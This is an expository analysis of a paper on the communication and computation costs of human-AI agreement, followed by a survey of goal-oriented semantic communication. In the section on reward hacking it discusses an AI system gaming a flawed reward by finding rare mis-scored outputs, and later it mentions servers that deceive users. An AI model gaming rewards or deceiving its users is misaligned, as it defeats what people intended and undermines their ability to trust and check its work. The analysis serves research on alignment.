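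For the rest of the conversation, Nayebi uses a limit of Ng²/(δε)² messages for each pair to agree, where g is the greatest distance across the network. Since g may be as large as N, this becomes N³/(δε)². For all pairs to agree at once, he replaces δ with δ/N², which multiplies the limit by N⁴ and gives N⁷/(δε)². With M objectives, each may fail with probability only δ/M, which adds a factor of M², and the agents repeat the whole process M times. The total is

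O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)) messages.

The second term covers the conversation after the agents have a common prior. Aaronson's own limit for N agents contains δ rather than δ², and using it would reduce this term to M²N⁵/(ε²δ).

Without its unknown constant factor, the formula gives about 5.5 million messages for one person and one AI with one objective, 2^20 states and ε = δ = 0.1. The number rises quickly with more agents or objectives.

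| Objectives (M) | Agents (N) | Messages to reach a common prior | Messages to agree after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4.2 million | 1.28 million |
| 1 | 10 | 105 million | 100 billion |
| 10 | 2 | 42 million | 1.28 billion |
| 10 | 10 | 1.05 billion | 100 trillion |

Nayebi shows that the limit has the same form when the agents use Aaronson's two-bit messages. The 5.5 million messages in the first example would then carry 11 million bits.

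Alice and Bob could agree with far less communication by telling each other their evidence directly. With 2^20 states, neither can have more than 2^20 groups, so each can name the group that contains the true state in 20 bits. Whenever Hellman and Samet's condition can be met, these 40 bits identify the state, and Alice and Bob agree exactly without a common prior. The limit of 4.2 million messages is so much larger because the proof relies on only one refinement at a time and continues until the agents have revealed nearly everything they know. With 2^40 states, the limit rises to 4.4 trillion messages, while naming both groups takes 80 bits.

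Nayebi acknowledges that some exchanges may produce refinements faster than his proof assumes. He still concludes that communication proportional to D, the number of states, is impractical, because D often grows exponentially with the length of a task's description. But the number of bits needed to name a state grows only in proportion to that length.

### Disagreements that no message can settle

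Agents can share their evidence by exchanging messages, but this gives them no new evidence. In the boiler example with the warning light, if the pressure is at level 1, Alice's gauge shows the lower half and Bob's light is off. Once they have told each other this, both know that the level is 1 or 2, and neither can learn more. Alice still thinks level 1 is three times as likely as level 2, so she gives it a probability of 3/4, while Bob gives it 1/2. Further conversation cannot bring their probabilities within 0.1 of each other.

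This contradicts Nayebi's theorem as he states it, and the error is in Lemma 1. In Hellman's example, before Alice and Bob receive any evidence, she announces 4/9 as the probability of the first four states and he announces 1/4. Each would announce the same number in every state, so neither can rule anything out, and the algorithm never gets past its first two steps. Hellman counted refinements that come from new signals about the world, but Nayebi's proof needs them to come from the conversation.

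The upper bound therefore needs another assumption, such as that the agents' combined evidence always identifies the true state. Even then, announcing expectations may not be enough. In the coin-toss problem, suppose Alice believes the tosses tend to match, so she gives a 30% chance that they differ, whichever result she sees. Bob believes they tend to differ, so he always says 70%. They could repeat these figures forever without learning each other's result.

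The more serious problem for a person and an AI is evidence that neither of them has. If they are considering whether a plan will cause harm in ten years, their combined evidence will rarely settle the question. Sharing all of it would always bring them to agreement if they had a common prior, but with different priors they may be unable to agree, however many messages they exchange.

### When the agents have limited computing power

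Nayebi also extends Aaronson's sampling method for bounded agents to N agents, M objectives and different priors. The agents must be able to evaluate an objective at any given state and draw random states from one another's priors. Nayebi treats these abilities as subroutines, each of which may take longer for people than for AI systems. An AI that could sample accurately from a person's prior would already have a good model of that person's beliefs, which is part of what the communication should provide.

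The agents add a small amount of random noise to their messages, for the same reason as in Aaronson's method. The noise follows a triangular distribution, so small errors are the most likely. Nayebi's proof requires the probability of different errors to change gradually, which rules out uniform noise because its probability drops suddenly to zero at the edges. The noise never exceeds α, which lies between ε/50 and ε/40, so at ε = 0.1 it is at most 0.0025. Nayebi also uses the noise as a simple model of agents that obscure their intentions.

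Aaronson's layered sampling requires one layer per message. Each sample requires B more in the next layer, where B is at least 1/α, so R messages require about B^R samples. A conversation of 5.5 million messages would need 5.5 million layers. Nayebi cites studies of how many levels deep people can reason about what others think that others think. One found a maximum of four, and another found at least seven in more natural tasks.

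The resulting time limit is

O(M · T · [B^(N²D · L) + B^(9M²N⁷/(δ₂ε)²)])

where L = ln(3MN²D/δ₁)/ln(1/α), and T is the combined time for every agent to run both subroutines once. The agents may fail to find a common prior with probability δ₁, and fail to agree after finding one with probability δ₂. The first exponent grows with D, so the time grows exponentially with the number of states.

Nayebi inverts the fraction inside the logarithm, which makes the exponent negative and the required communication smaller as D increases. The formula above corrects this to match his description of the result, but the proof in his first version doesn't support the corrected formula either. He needs to show that a long wait for an informative message is unlikely, but his upper bound on that probability increases with each round, so it never guarantees that the message will appear.

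Taken literally, the corrected formula gives an impossibly large number of steps. For the person and the AI with 2^20 states, ε = 0.1, δ₁ = δ₂ = 0.05 and B = 400, the two exponents are about 14 million and 46 million, and the number of steps has about 120 million digits. Most of those digits come from the second exponent, which doesn't depend on D.

In Nayebi's most extreme example, the agents must also seem like ideal Bayesians to Aaronson's referee. For two agents with a common prior, one objective, and ε, δ and the referee's tolerance all set to 1/2, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* estimates about 10^(10^13.28) subroutine calls. That number has some 19 trillion digits, while the estimated number of atoms in the universe has 80. The paper's first version gave a number with about 26 billion digits for the same example. The later formula multiplies the main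 exponent by 729.

These figures are upper limits for one way of imitating ideal Bayesians, so they don't show that agreement must take that long. Aaronson's limit for ideal agents with a common prior is eight messages at ε = δ = 1/2. His limit on the computation for two bounded agents, at the same ε and δ, is a number with about 11,000 digits rather than 19 trillion. The calibrated parties that Collina and colleagues studied can agree without simulating each other, provided they learn the outcome after each conversation.

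The structure of the agents' beliefs can also greatly reduce the computation they need. Nayebi gives the example of a state made up of independent yes-or-no facts. Twenty such facts produce 2^20 possible states, but an agent who learns some of the facts can fix those and sample the others one by one, in about 20 steps. He doubts that real problems divide so neatly, and leaves open which important ones can be sampled efficiently.

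In his June 2026 slides for *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi argues that people should avoid in practice anything that is inefficient even for ideal, cooperative agents. Supporting that advice requires lower bounds, which he also offers. His upper bounds cannot support it, because a slow protocol may have a fast alternative, as the 40-bit exchange shows.

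## Which costs can no protocol avoid, and do the proofs hold?

A theorem showing that agreement requires a lot of communication must cover every protocol, or at least every protocol of a stated kind. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* compares eight frameworks for agreement and alignment, and lists such lower bounds for only two, Aaronson's and its own. It states four such bounds.

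| Proposition | Protocols covered | Claimed minimum, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | MN² log(1/ε) bits |
| 2 | "Smooth" protocols, which leave the agents' beliefs closer together than they began | MN²(ν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| 3 | Protocols with gradual updating that first establish a common prior | MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| 5 | Protocols in which bounded agents prepare by sampling from priors | 1/ν samples |

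Under the propositions, some objectives and priors require this much communication, which is the usual form for a worst-case bound. But agents with different priors may be unable to agree at all. Any lower bound, even a trillion bits, is then trivially true because no protocol reaches agreement. The bounds are informative only if they also hold for agents who can agree.

### Two agents and many objectives

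The two-agent case of Proposition 1 is sound. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a random number between 0 and 1, and the objective is the average of the two. After they talk, Alice's estimate is half her own number plus half the value she expects for Bob's, given the messages. If Bob's number and the messages stay fixed, his estimate stays fixed too, while hers moves half as much as her number does. Their estimates are therefore within ε of each other only if her number lies in one interval of width 4ε.

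If Alice sends b bits, at most 2^b different conversations are possible for any given number of Bob's. Their windows cover at most 2^b × 4ε of the range. To cover a share of 1 − δ, she needs

b ≥ log₂((1 − δ)/(4ε))

which is the same as Aaronson's bound. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, Alice must send at least five bits, and by the same argument so must Bob. They share a prior throughout, so this cost has nothing to do with different starting beliefs.

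The factor M also holds if the objectives are unrelated. Suppose Alice and Bob have a separate pair of random numbers for each of M objectives. They agree on everything only if each of Alice's numbers falls in its own window, so a single conversation covers at most a fraction (4ε)^M of the possibilities. To have a 90% chance of agreeing on all of 100 objectives with the same ε, Alice must send at least 465 bits. No encoding can avoid this growth, because each number is a new unknown.

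Nayebi notes that the bound becomes exponential in the length of a task's description if there are about as many objectives as states. His June 2026 slides for *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* give the example of one objective per state. But such objectives can be related. Suppose there are 2^20 states, and each objective gives a score of 1 to its own state and 0 to every other. If Alice and Bob's combined evidence identifies the true state, they can name their groups in 40 bits and settle all the objectives at once. For the required communication to grow with M, each objective must depend on something that the messages about the others leave unknown. The framework doesn't require this, since the first version of the paper explicitly allows objectives to share states.

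### Does the cost grow with the number of pairs?

The first version of Nayebi's paper gets the factor N² by giving each agent a number, making the objective the sum of the numbers, applying the two-agent bound to every pair, and adding up the results. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, and at ε = 0.01, N² log₂(1/ε) is about 66,000 bits.

The addition counts the same bits many times, because one message can serve many pairs. Suppose all the numbers lie between 0 and 1, and one of the 100 agents acts as coordinator. The other 99 each round their number to one of 128 levels and send it to the coordinator in seven bits. The coordinator adds up the rounded numbers, including its own, and returns the total to each agent in 14 bits. The whole exchange takes 2,079 bits.

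Every agent now has the same total and corrects it only for the rounding of its own number, so any two estimates differ by at most 1/128, which is less than 0.01. If the estimates must also be within 0.01 of the true sum, the agents can round more finely and exchange 3,267 bits. The number of bits grows in proportion to N log(N/ε), so doubling the number of agents slightly more than doubles it, whereas a number proportional to N² would quadruple.

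The network's structure doesn't make the N² necessary either. In a ring, where agents can talk only to their neighbours, they can pass a running total around once and then pass the final total around again. That takes 198 messages of at most 14 bits each, or fewer than 3,000 bits. The AAAI version describes a framework in which agents broadcast their messages, which makes sharing even easier.

Another problem is that the sum can be as large as 100, but the framework requires every objective to lie between 0 and 1. Dividing by 100 fixes the range, but each agent's own number then moves the objective by at most 0.01. Since the agents all expect the same of the numbers they haven't seen, their estimates agree to within 0.01 without communicating. With N agents, agreeing on the average of their numbers requires no communication unless ε is smaller than 1/N.

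A different objective gives a valid bound that grows with N. Suppose the objective is the first agent's number, which the other 99 know nothing about. Each of them must end up with an estimate close to that number, so each must receive roughly log₂(1/ε) bits. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the 99 agents must receive more than 500 bits in total if all messages are private, and 594 bits are enough. If the first agent can broadcast, it needs to send only six bits.

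With private messages and unrelated objectives, the communication required can therefore be as high as MN log(1/ε). Some other objective might require N² even among agents who can agree, but proving this would require an argument that doesn't count the same message once for each pair of agents.

### Agents whose beliefs must end up closer

Proposition 2 proves a higher minimum but covers fewer protocols. It applies only to smooth protocols, which must bring the agents' beliefs about the state closer together, as measured by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two agents give to any event. Two agents with no evidence start ν/2 apart, and a smooth protocol must leave them less than ν/2 − δ apart. If ν is 0.4 and δ is 0.1, the agents start 0.2 apart and must finish less than 0.1 apart.

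Agreement on an objective doesn't require this. If a boiler is equally dangerous at pressure levels 1 and 4, Alice can be sure it is at level 1 and Bob can be sure it is at level 4, and they still agree on the danger. A smooth protocol would also have to bring their beliefs about the level closer together, so it probably requires more communication.

The proposition adds very little. It replaces log(1/ε) with ν + log(1/ε) and assumes that ν is at most 1. When ε is 1/2 or less, log₂(1/ε) is at least 1, so adding ν can at most double the expression. At ε = 0.01, the largest allowed ν raises it from 6.6 to 7.6. Ω notation ignores constant factors, so Propositions 1 and 2 give the same growth rate for any useful tolerance, although Nayebi describes the result as "strictly improved". The new term can matter only when ε is above 1/2, where the agents may differ by more than half the scale and still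 count as agreeing.

### Protocols that first establish a common prior

Proposition 3 gives the only lower bound on communication that grows with D, the smallest number of states that any of the M objectives has. It supports Nayebi's claim that his upper and lower bounds nearly match, and he presents it in his slides as the lower bound for "well-behaved" communication between Bayesians.

It covers protocols with bounded Bayes factors. A message's Bayes factor is how many times as likely the message is in one state as in another, and the listener should multiply the odds between those states by that factor. If Alice is three times as likely to send a message at level 1 as at level 2, Bob should triple his odds in favour of level 1. A message of b bits can have a Bayes factor of at most β^b, for some fixed β greater than 1. When β is 3, one bit can at most triple the odds and two bits can at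 most multiply them by nine.

Nayebi defends this condition by arguing that rational agents with limited computing power usually change their beliefs gradually. But the condition excludes every message that rules out a state, because the odds against that state would become infinite. Alice couldn't just report that her gauge shows the lower half of the range. She would have to add noise, so that Bob could never be certain what it showed. Nayebi reports that his two-bit messages can meet the condition with β = 3 with a small overhead.

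The protocols must also reach agreement through Hellman and Samet's canonical equalities, which the agents' posteriors must satisfy if a single prior could have produced them. The equalities fail in the boiler example with the warning light, where Alice and Bob compare levels 1 and 2 directly and get different ratios. Indirect comparisons must match too. If Alice compares level 1 with level 2 and Bob compares level 2 with level 3, the product of their ratios compares level 1 with level 3, and every other route between those levels must give the same result.

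Finally, the agents' partitions must be connected and tight. They are connected if some chain of such comparisons links every pair of states, and tight if there is only one chain. The boiler with Bob's first gauge meets both conditions. Alice compares levels 1 and 2, Bob compares 2 and 3, and Alice compares 3 and 4.

These last two conditions undermine the bound. If only one chain connects any two states, there is no second chain to conflict with it, so the canonical equalities hold whatever the agents believe, and a common prior exists before they communicate. The agents can calculate this prior without exchanging a bit, because the framework already requires them to know what each of them would announce in every state. The term Dν is supposed to measure the communication needed to establish a common prior, but under the proposition's own assumptions, none is needed.

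A larger boiler shows how far the bound can be from the real cost. Suppose it has 2^20 pressure levels. Alice's gauge groups them as 1–2, 3–4 and so on, while Bob's groups them as 2–3, 4–5 and so on, leaving the first and last levels on their own. Alice starts with all levels equally likely. Bob starts with each level in the lower half three times as likely as each level in the upper half, so ν is 0.5. The proposition assumes at least two objectives, so suppose there are two separate boilers like this. At ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 4 million bits, before a constant factor that depends on β.

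Alice and Bob have each narrowed the level to two possibilities. If Alice numbers her groups in order, the two levels that Bob considers possible belong to neighbouring groups of hers, so she can tell him which is correct by saying whether her group's number is odd or even. Bob can do the same for her. Both then know the exact level after two bits, and four bits are enough for both boilers.

Bounded Bayes factors rule out such definite messages, but Alice and Bob can send noisy copies of them. If each copy is correct with probability 3/4, it is three times as likely to be sent in one case as in the other, which satisfies the condition with β = 3. After 25 copies in each direction, they agree to within 0.1 about a given boiler with probability over 95%, whatever the true level is. Two boilers take 100 bits, even if there are a trillion levels.

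The proposition allows arbitrarily extreme priors, which can greatly increase the number of bits needed for agreement. Suppose Alice thinks that level 1 is 3^1,000 times as likely as level 2, and Bob's evidence shows that the level is 2. Each bit can shift her odds by a factor of 3 at most, so she needs about 1,000 bits before she thinks the two equally likely. Forcing a million bits this way would take odds with more than 477,000 digits. The same is true of a boiler with only four levels, because the number of bits depends on Alice's near-certainty and not on the number of states. Nor does it depend on ν, which can't exceed 2 however certain Alice is.

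Measuring ν by Hellman's original distance doesn't help, because that distance is always zero for tight partitions, so the term Dν would vanish.

Even if Proposition 3 were correct, methods that need less communication could still exist, because it doesn't cover agents who describe their evidence to each other without first constructing a common prior, or who send messages that rule out states. The upper and lower bounds also wouldn't be close in the ordinary sense. Nayebi calls them tight up to "an additive polynomial term", meaning the messages that agents exchange after they have a common prior. In the earlier example with ten agents and ten objectives, that term is nearly 100,000 times as large as the one that grows with D.

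### Looking for a rare state by sampling

Proposition 5 counts computation instead of communication. It applies to Aaronson's layered sampling, which bounded agents carry out before the first message. Nayebi shows that two agents whose priors are ν apart can still need on the order of 1/ν samples.

The construction relies on a rare state that random sampling can easily miss, and this part of the argument is correct. Suppose Bob gives a certain hazard a probability of one in a thousand, while Alice gives it zero, and their priors otherwise match almost exactly. Someone who draws 1,000 random states from Bob's prior has a 37% chance of never seeing the hazard. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 3,000 draws.

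Nayebi makes 1/ν exponential in D by setting ν to roughly e^(−D). With 50 states, finding the difference would then take more than 10^21 samples. But the number of samples needed depends on how rare the hazard is, which the number of states doesn't determine. If Bob considers all 50 states equally likely, the hazard has a 2% chance, and 150 samples will probably reveal it. A problem with only three states can have a hazard with a probability of one in 10^21.

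A difference this small also can't matter to agents who only need their average scores to be close. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so moving some probability to one state changes the average by at most the amount moved. Before they receive evidence, two agents whose priors are ν apart therefore have expected scores that differ by no more than ν/2. With 20 states and ν = e^(−20), that is at most about one in a billion. If ε is 0.01, the agents already agree and have no reason to look for the needle. A disagreement of more than 0.01 requires ν to be above 0.02, which means 1/ν is below 50.

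Evidence can turn a tiny difference between Alice and Bob into a sharp disagreement, as an alarm might if it ruled out almost everything except the hazard. But such evidence is also rare. If they both receive the same evidence, the chance that it leaves them more than ε apart is at most ν/ε, or about one in five million in the example with 20 states. The framework allows disagreements this unlikely unless δ is smaller still.

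People still can't ignore rare catastrophes. Nayebi points out that the framework can also model rare events, and an objective can be chosen so that they count. Suppose an AI system will carry out a billion tasks, and Bob believes that each has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster, while Alice believes there is no risk. This disagreement barely affects the average score per task. But if the objective is the chance of at least one disaster over all the tasks, Bob's estimate is 63% and Alice's is zero. Another possible objective is the average of only the worst outcomes, which financial risk managers call conditional value at risk. With either objective, the agents need to know about the hazard, and finding it by random sampling would take about 3 billion tasks for 95% confidence.

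The cost still comes from sampling. If Bob knows about the hazard, he can tell Alice, and naming one possibility among a billion takes 30 bits. A hazard that neither of them has thought of is a greater danger, but Proposition 5 doesn't cover it. The agents sample from their own priors, so they will never draw a state that both assign zero probability. Finding such a hazard requires new evidence about the world.

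### From missed states to reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores well on the reward used to train or test it without doing what people intended. Nayebi infers from Proposition 5 that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. The reason given in the abstract of *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* is that "rare high-loss states are systematically under-covered". He repeats the claim in his slides, for bounded agents in large state spaces.

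Reward hacking requires a state where the reward is wrong and a system that finds and favours that state. Proposition 5 includes neither. All the agents in the framework use the same scores, which are assumed to be what people want, and nothing in the framework trains a system to seek high scores. A state that testers miss need not lead to reward hacking, because the reward could still be correct in that state or the system might be unable to reach it.

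Nayebi adds that Proposition 3 extends the conclusion to agents with unlimited computing power. But Proposition 3 concerns how many bits agents need to agree in belief, so it has the same gap, as well as the problem with its factor of D.

A better argument for worrying about states that testers miss is that optimisation selects for high scores, however rare they are. Suppose a reward is badly wrong for one output in a million, and gives that output the highest possible score. A tester who checks 10,000 random outputs has a 99% chance of missing the error. A system that generates 10 million candidates and keeps the one with the highest score will almost certainly choose that output. Reward hacking is therefore likely whenever the reward contains such an error and the system searches hard enough, but the argument doesn't show that every reward contains one.

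Nayebi's practical advice depends only on this weaker conclusion. He recommends that testers focus on the parts of the state space that matter most for safety, search them adversarially, and set separate tolerances for each part. If testers can identify a small class of outputs in which the error affects one in a hundred, 300 random checks within that class give a 95% chance of finding it. Sampling from all outputs would take about 3 million checks for the same chance.

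## What does it cost to convey a goal without a shared language or context?

The theorems in the previous sections assume that the listener understands every message. For example, when Alice sends "high", Bob knows that her estimate is well above Charlie's. Shannon's theory, too, covers only the delivery of the right symbols. Sudan (2009), in *Universal Semantic Communication*, gives the example of a presentation that worked on his old laptop but looked wrong on his new one, although every bit of the file was intact.

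The counting argument also assumes shared context. Alice can pick out one of 2^20 goals in 20 bits if she and Bob have the same numbered list. Without the list, Bob learns nothing from those bits about what she wants.

In *Universal Semantic Communication I*, Juba and Sudan (2007) asked whether two intelligent beings could communicate meaningfully without any common language or background. They began with a user who has a hard yes-or-no question and a server that can answer it but may use any language. The questions come from PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though perhaps only after an enormous amount of time. For the hardest problems in this class, they found a single user strategy that gets correct answers in a reasonable time from every server that would help some efficient user. The strategy uses interactive proofs, in which the user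 asks follow-up questions that are likely to expose a wrong answer, so the user can check an answer it couldn't have found alone. No such strategy exists for problems outside PSPACE.

### Telling whether it worked

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) extended this approach to goals of every kind. Its model has a user with a goal, a server that may be able to help, and a world that contains everything else. An imaginary referee judges from the state of the world whether the user is succeeding. If the goal is to print documents, the referee compares the printed pages with the documents the user meant to print. Because the referee judges only the state of the world, the goal doesn't depend on the language the user and server use.

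A goal usually covers an endless series of tasks, and the user achieves it if the number of failures is finite. A server is helpful if at least one user strategy achieves the goal with it. A universal strategy achieves the goal with every helpful server, even if the user doesn't know at the start which one it has.

Universal strategies depend on sensing, the user's ability to tell whether it is making progress. Sensing must be safe, meaning that a lack of progress eventually produces a negative signal. It must also be viable, meaning that for each helpful server, some strategy succeeds and eventually stops triggering negative signals. For example, someone printing documents can sense progress by looking at the pages, but not if the printer is in another building and they never hear what came out.

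With good sensing, the user can try strategies in turn. It lists all the ways it might communicate with the server, such as all the file formats a printer might accept, and starts with the first. If a negative signal appears after a strategy's trial period, the user moves on to the next. It never abandons a strategy that works, because a working strategy produces no negative signals after its trial period.

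Goldreich and colleagues also limit the number of errors the user makes. Suppose each strategy has a trial period of ten rounds, and sensing detects any failure within ten rounds. If the first strategy on the list is right, the user makes at most 20 errors. If the hundredth is right, the limit is 3,980 errors on average, because each of the 99 wrong strategies can cause up to 40, so it makes sense to put the most likely languages first. But if the list contains every possible program in order of length, a program that takes 30 bits to describe may have a billion others ahead of it. Goldreich and colleagues present the method as a proof that communication is possible and don't recommend using it in practice.

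A universal strategy may still exist when the user learns the referee's verdict on each round only after a long delay, but the number of errors can grow in proportion to the delay. For example, if a person's instructions to an AI system cause harm only after ten years, the person could keep giving them for all ten. Goldreich and colleagues proved that a task that happens only once has no universal strategy without sensing.

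The method also requires mistakes to be reversible. A server counts as helpful only if some user can succeed with it from any state it may be in. A server that locks permanently after three wrong messages doesn't qualify, because nobody can succeed once it has locked. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee when a single misunderstood instruction could do permanent damage.

In other respects, the definition of helpfulness is very weak. A server counts as helpful even if it serves only users who add a long prefix to every message and deceives everyone else. Goldreich and colleagues used such servers to prove that if a user's sensing is reliable with a broad enough class of helpful servers, its chance of missing a failure at most doubles when the user faces any other server, including one that helps nobody. So if people know only that an AI system would be useful to someone who addressed it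 in the right way, they need a way to check its work that would also catch a deceptive system.

### Guessing a password

In general, a user can't do much better than trying strategies one at a time. Goldreich and colleagues proved this by modifying a helpful server to ignore every message that doesn't begin with a k-bit password. The server is still helpful, because a user who knows the password can succeed as before.

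A user who doesn't know the password gets only silence until it sends the right one, and each message tests one possibility. If the password is chosen at random from 2^k possibilities, the chance of finding it within m messages is at most m/2^k. After 2^(k−1) messages, the user therefore has at least a 50% chance of having failed every time. If every failed round counts as an error, the average number of errors is at least 2^(k−2). So for any strategy the user chooses, at least one password leads to at least that many errors on average.

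The minimum is 262,144 errors for a 20-bit password and about 275 billion for a 40-bit password. When the referee may withhold judgment in some rounds, the proven minimum falls to 2^((k−3)/2), or about 362 errors for 20 bits. The password is no easier to find, but fewer of the failed rounds count as errors.

Someone who already shared a language with the user could tell it the password in 20 bits. Guessing takes much longer because each attempt reveals very little. A first guess at a 20-bit password is almost certain to fail, so its result carries only about 0.00002 bits on average. The counting argument still holds, but the user needs far more messages than the minimum it gives.

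### Expecting the same conventions

Juba and Sudan (2011) pointed out in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs* that the overhead should depend on why the server has a password. If the server's designer wanted to keep strangers out, the high overhead is intentional. But some passwords are conventions that the designer expects users to know, such as the characters "%!PS-Adobe" at the start of a file for a PostScript printer.

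One model represents the server's intentions as a probability distribution over the user strategies that the server is meant to work with. The user has its own distribution over the strategies that a typical server might accept. The agreement between the two is the sum, over all strategies, of the smaller of the two probabilities. It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no strategy in common.

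The user draws strategies at random from its own probabilities instead of following a fixed list. Suppose the agreement is 0.1 and the server's intended users take one minute on average to get an answer. At most 5% of these users can take 20 minutes or longer, or the average would exceed one minute. Even if all the slow strategies fall within the 10% overlap, at least 5% of the user's draws will be strategies that work within 20 minutes. The user therefore needs about 20 draws on average, or 400 minutes if it gives each the full 20. In practice, it also has to check the answers and find suitable time limits by trial and error. Juba and Sudan proved that the total time grows roughly with the square of 1 divided by the agreement, apart from logarithmic factors and the time spent checking.

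The password bound still applies. If the user thinks all k-bit passwords are equally likely and the server accepts only one, their agreement is 1/2^k, and the search takes exponential time. But if the user gives the conventional password a 10% chance, the agreement is 0.1 however long the password is. The search time therefore depends on how predictable the password is to the user. A user who is unsure which of two theories describes servers' conventions can give each theory half the probability, which slows the search by only a constant factor.

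Designers can help by building servers that accept many kinds of user. Juba and Sudan give the example of a laptop's USB port, which works with a memory stick or a printer once the device has identified itself. They also describe a server that can work efficiently with exponentially many different users, but they must all identify themselves in one fixed language that the server already knows.

Juba and Vempala's *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals Is Equivalent to On-Line Learning* proved that efficient users in this model depend on a common belief under which every server in the class was designed to be efficient. The common prior of the agreement theorems therefore reappears as an assumption about how others are likely to communicate.

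Juba and Vempala also found cases where the user can avoid an exponential number of failed attempts. They showed that, for certain simple goals, finding a universal strategy is equivalent to online learning, in which a learner makes a series of predictions and tries to limit its mistakes. Suppose one of 2^20 possible rules correctly predicts a series of yes-or-no answers, and the learner hears the right answer after each prediction. If it always follows the majority of the remaining rules, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most 20 mistakes. A wrong password eliminates only one possibility. The number of failed attempts needed to learn what someone wants therefore depends on how much each failure reveals, and can be about the number of possibilities or only the logarithm of that number.

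### A shared language but different expectations

People who speak the same language can still misunderstand each other if they have different expectations about what the other will say. Efficient codes are especially vulnerable to this. If Alice and Bob share a prior, she can send "1" for the most likely instruction, "2" for the next, and so on. But if she thinks "open the valve" is most likely and he thinks "close the valve" is, he will close the valve when she sends "1" to have it opened.

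*Compression without a common prior* (Juba, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) presents a code that still works when Alice and Bob have different priors. Alice and Bob share a dictionary that gives every instruction one random word of each length. Several instructions can have the same word, and Bob picks the one he thinks most likely. Alice must therefore choose a word that he can't misinterpret.

She needs a limit on how much her prior and Bob's differ. Let Δ be a number such that, for every instruction, their probabilities differ by a factor of at most 2^Δ. If Δ is 1, neither probability is more than twice the other, as in this example.

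| Instruction | Alice's probability | Bob's probability | One-bit word | Two-bit word | Three-bit word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the valve | 55% | 42% | 1 | 01 | 100 |
| Close the valve | 42% | 55% | 1 | 10 | 011 |
| Replace the boiler | 3% | 3% | 1 | 01 | 110 |

Alice can't see Bob's column and knows only that each of his probabilities is between half and twice her own. A word is safe if she thinks her intended instruction is more than four times as likely as any other instruction with the same word. The factor of four covers the worst case, in which Bob's probability is half hers for the intended instruction and twice hers for the alternative.

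Alice can't tell Bob to open the valve by sending "1", because "1" could also mean closing it, which is almost as likely. She can send "01", because its only other meaning is replacing the boiler, and she thinks opening the valve is more than 18 times as likely. Bob also thinks opening the valve is more likely, so he understands her. To tell him to replace the boiler, she sends "110", because he would take "01" to mean opening the valve.

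In general, an alternative can cause confusion only if its probability is at least p/2^(2Δ), where p is Alice's probability for the instruction she has in mind. Since the probabilities can't add up to more than 1, there are fewer than 2^(2Δ)/p such alternatives. A word of about log₂(1/p) + 2Δ bits has as many possible values as there are alternatives, and each further bit halves the chance that one of them shares the word. Alice needs at most two further bits on average. Averaged over everything she might say, the length of her message is at most

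H(P) + 2Δ + 2 bits,

where H(P) is the entropy of her prior.

With only three instructions, the code saves nothing, because Alice and Bob could number them in two bits. It is more useful for long lists. Suppose there are 2^20 possible instructions, but some are so much likelier than others that Alice's prior has an entropy of only 5 bits. Numbering the instructions takes 20 bits. If her probabilities and Bob's differ by a factor of at most 2, the code takes no more than 9 bits on average. A factor of 8 raises this limit to 13 bits, and a factor of 64 raises it to 19. Beyond a factor of about 90, the limit exceeds the 20 bits needed for numbering.

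Juba and colleagues showed that no code of this kind can do better than H(P) + Δ bits for every prior, while their code needs almost 2Δ extra bits for some priors. *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding* (Braverman and Juba, 2018) examines how much of the extra length is necessary, both when Bob must always understand correctly and when he may sometimes fail.

Alice and Bob never establish a common prior, the step that makes Nayebi's bounds depend on the number of states. Bob only has to understand what Alice means, without coming to share her beliefs, and the extra communication depends on Δ rather than on the length of the list. But Δ is a stricter measure than prior distance, because it depends on the largest ratio between the probabilities they give the same instruction. If Bob gives zero probability to an instruction that Alice might send, Δ is infinite, even if their prior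 distance is almost zero.

The code also requires ambiguity. If every word had the same single meaning in every context, then with 2^20 instructions, at least one would need a word of 19 bits or more on average, even when Alice and Bob were both certain that she would send it. Some misunderstandings matter more than others, but Juba and colleagues acknowledge that their code treats them all alike. They suggest that a speaker might take more care to avoid the most serious ones.

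Bob has to be much more cooperative here than a helpful server. He has to use the same dictionary as Alice, follow the agreed decoding rule and want to understand her. Alice must also know Δ in advance, unless she can check whether he understood. In that case, she can start with a small value and try again with a larger one when he gets it wrong.

### When the dictionaries don't match

*Communication with Imperfectly Shared Randomness* (Canonne, Guruswami and colleagues, 2014) studies agents whose random bits almost match, since it is odd to assume that two people with different expectations have exactly the same random dictionary. Bob's copy of the bits is the same as Alice's, except that each bit has a small chance of being flipped.

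The code for different priors still works, although Bob may now sometimes fail to understand. Alice sends longer words, and Bob allows for differences in spelling when he looks them up. If 5% of the bits are flipped, the message must be about 40% longer, plus a constant that depends on the noise and on how often Bob may fail. Testing whether two strings are equal also still takes little communication, however long they are.

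Canonne and colleagues proved that some other problems that take k bits with perfectly shared randomness need a number of bits exponential in k when the copies differ. They also proved that, apart from constant factors, the agents never need more than 2^k bits or k + log₂ n bits, whichever is smaller, where n is the length of their inputs.

The second limit often makes the exponential increase irrelevant. If k is 10 and the inputs are a million bits long, 2^k is 1,024, but k + log₂ n is only about 30. The exponential increase matters when log₂ n is very large, as it is when the agents might be talking about almost anything.

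Errors in a shared context matter more when descriptions are long. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same list of 1,024 random items. Alice can point to any item in ten bits, however long its description is. But if 5% of the bits in Bob's list are flipped, a 20-bit description has a 36% chance of being identical in both lists, and a 1,000-bit description has almost no chance. Repairing the list first would take many bits, since Canonne and colleagues showed that agreeing on a new random string takes a number of bits proportional to its length.

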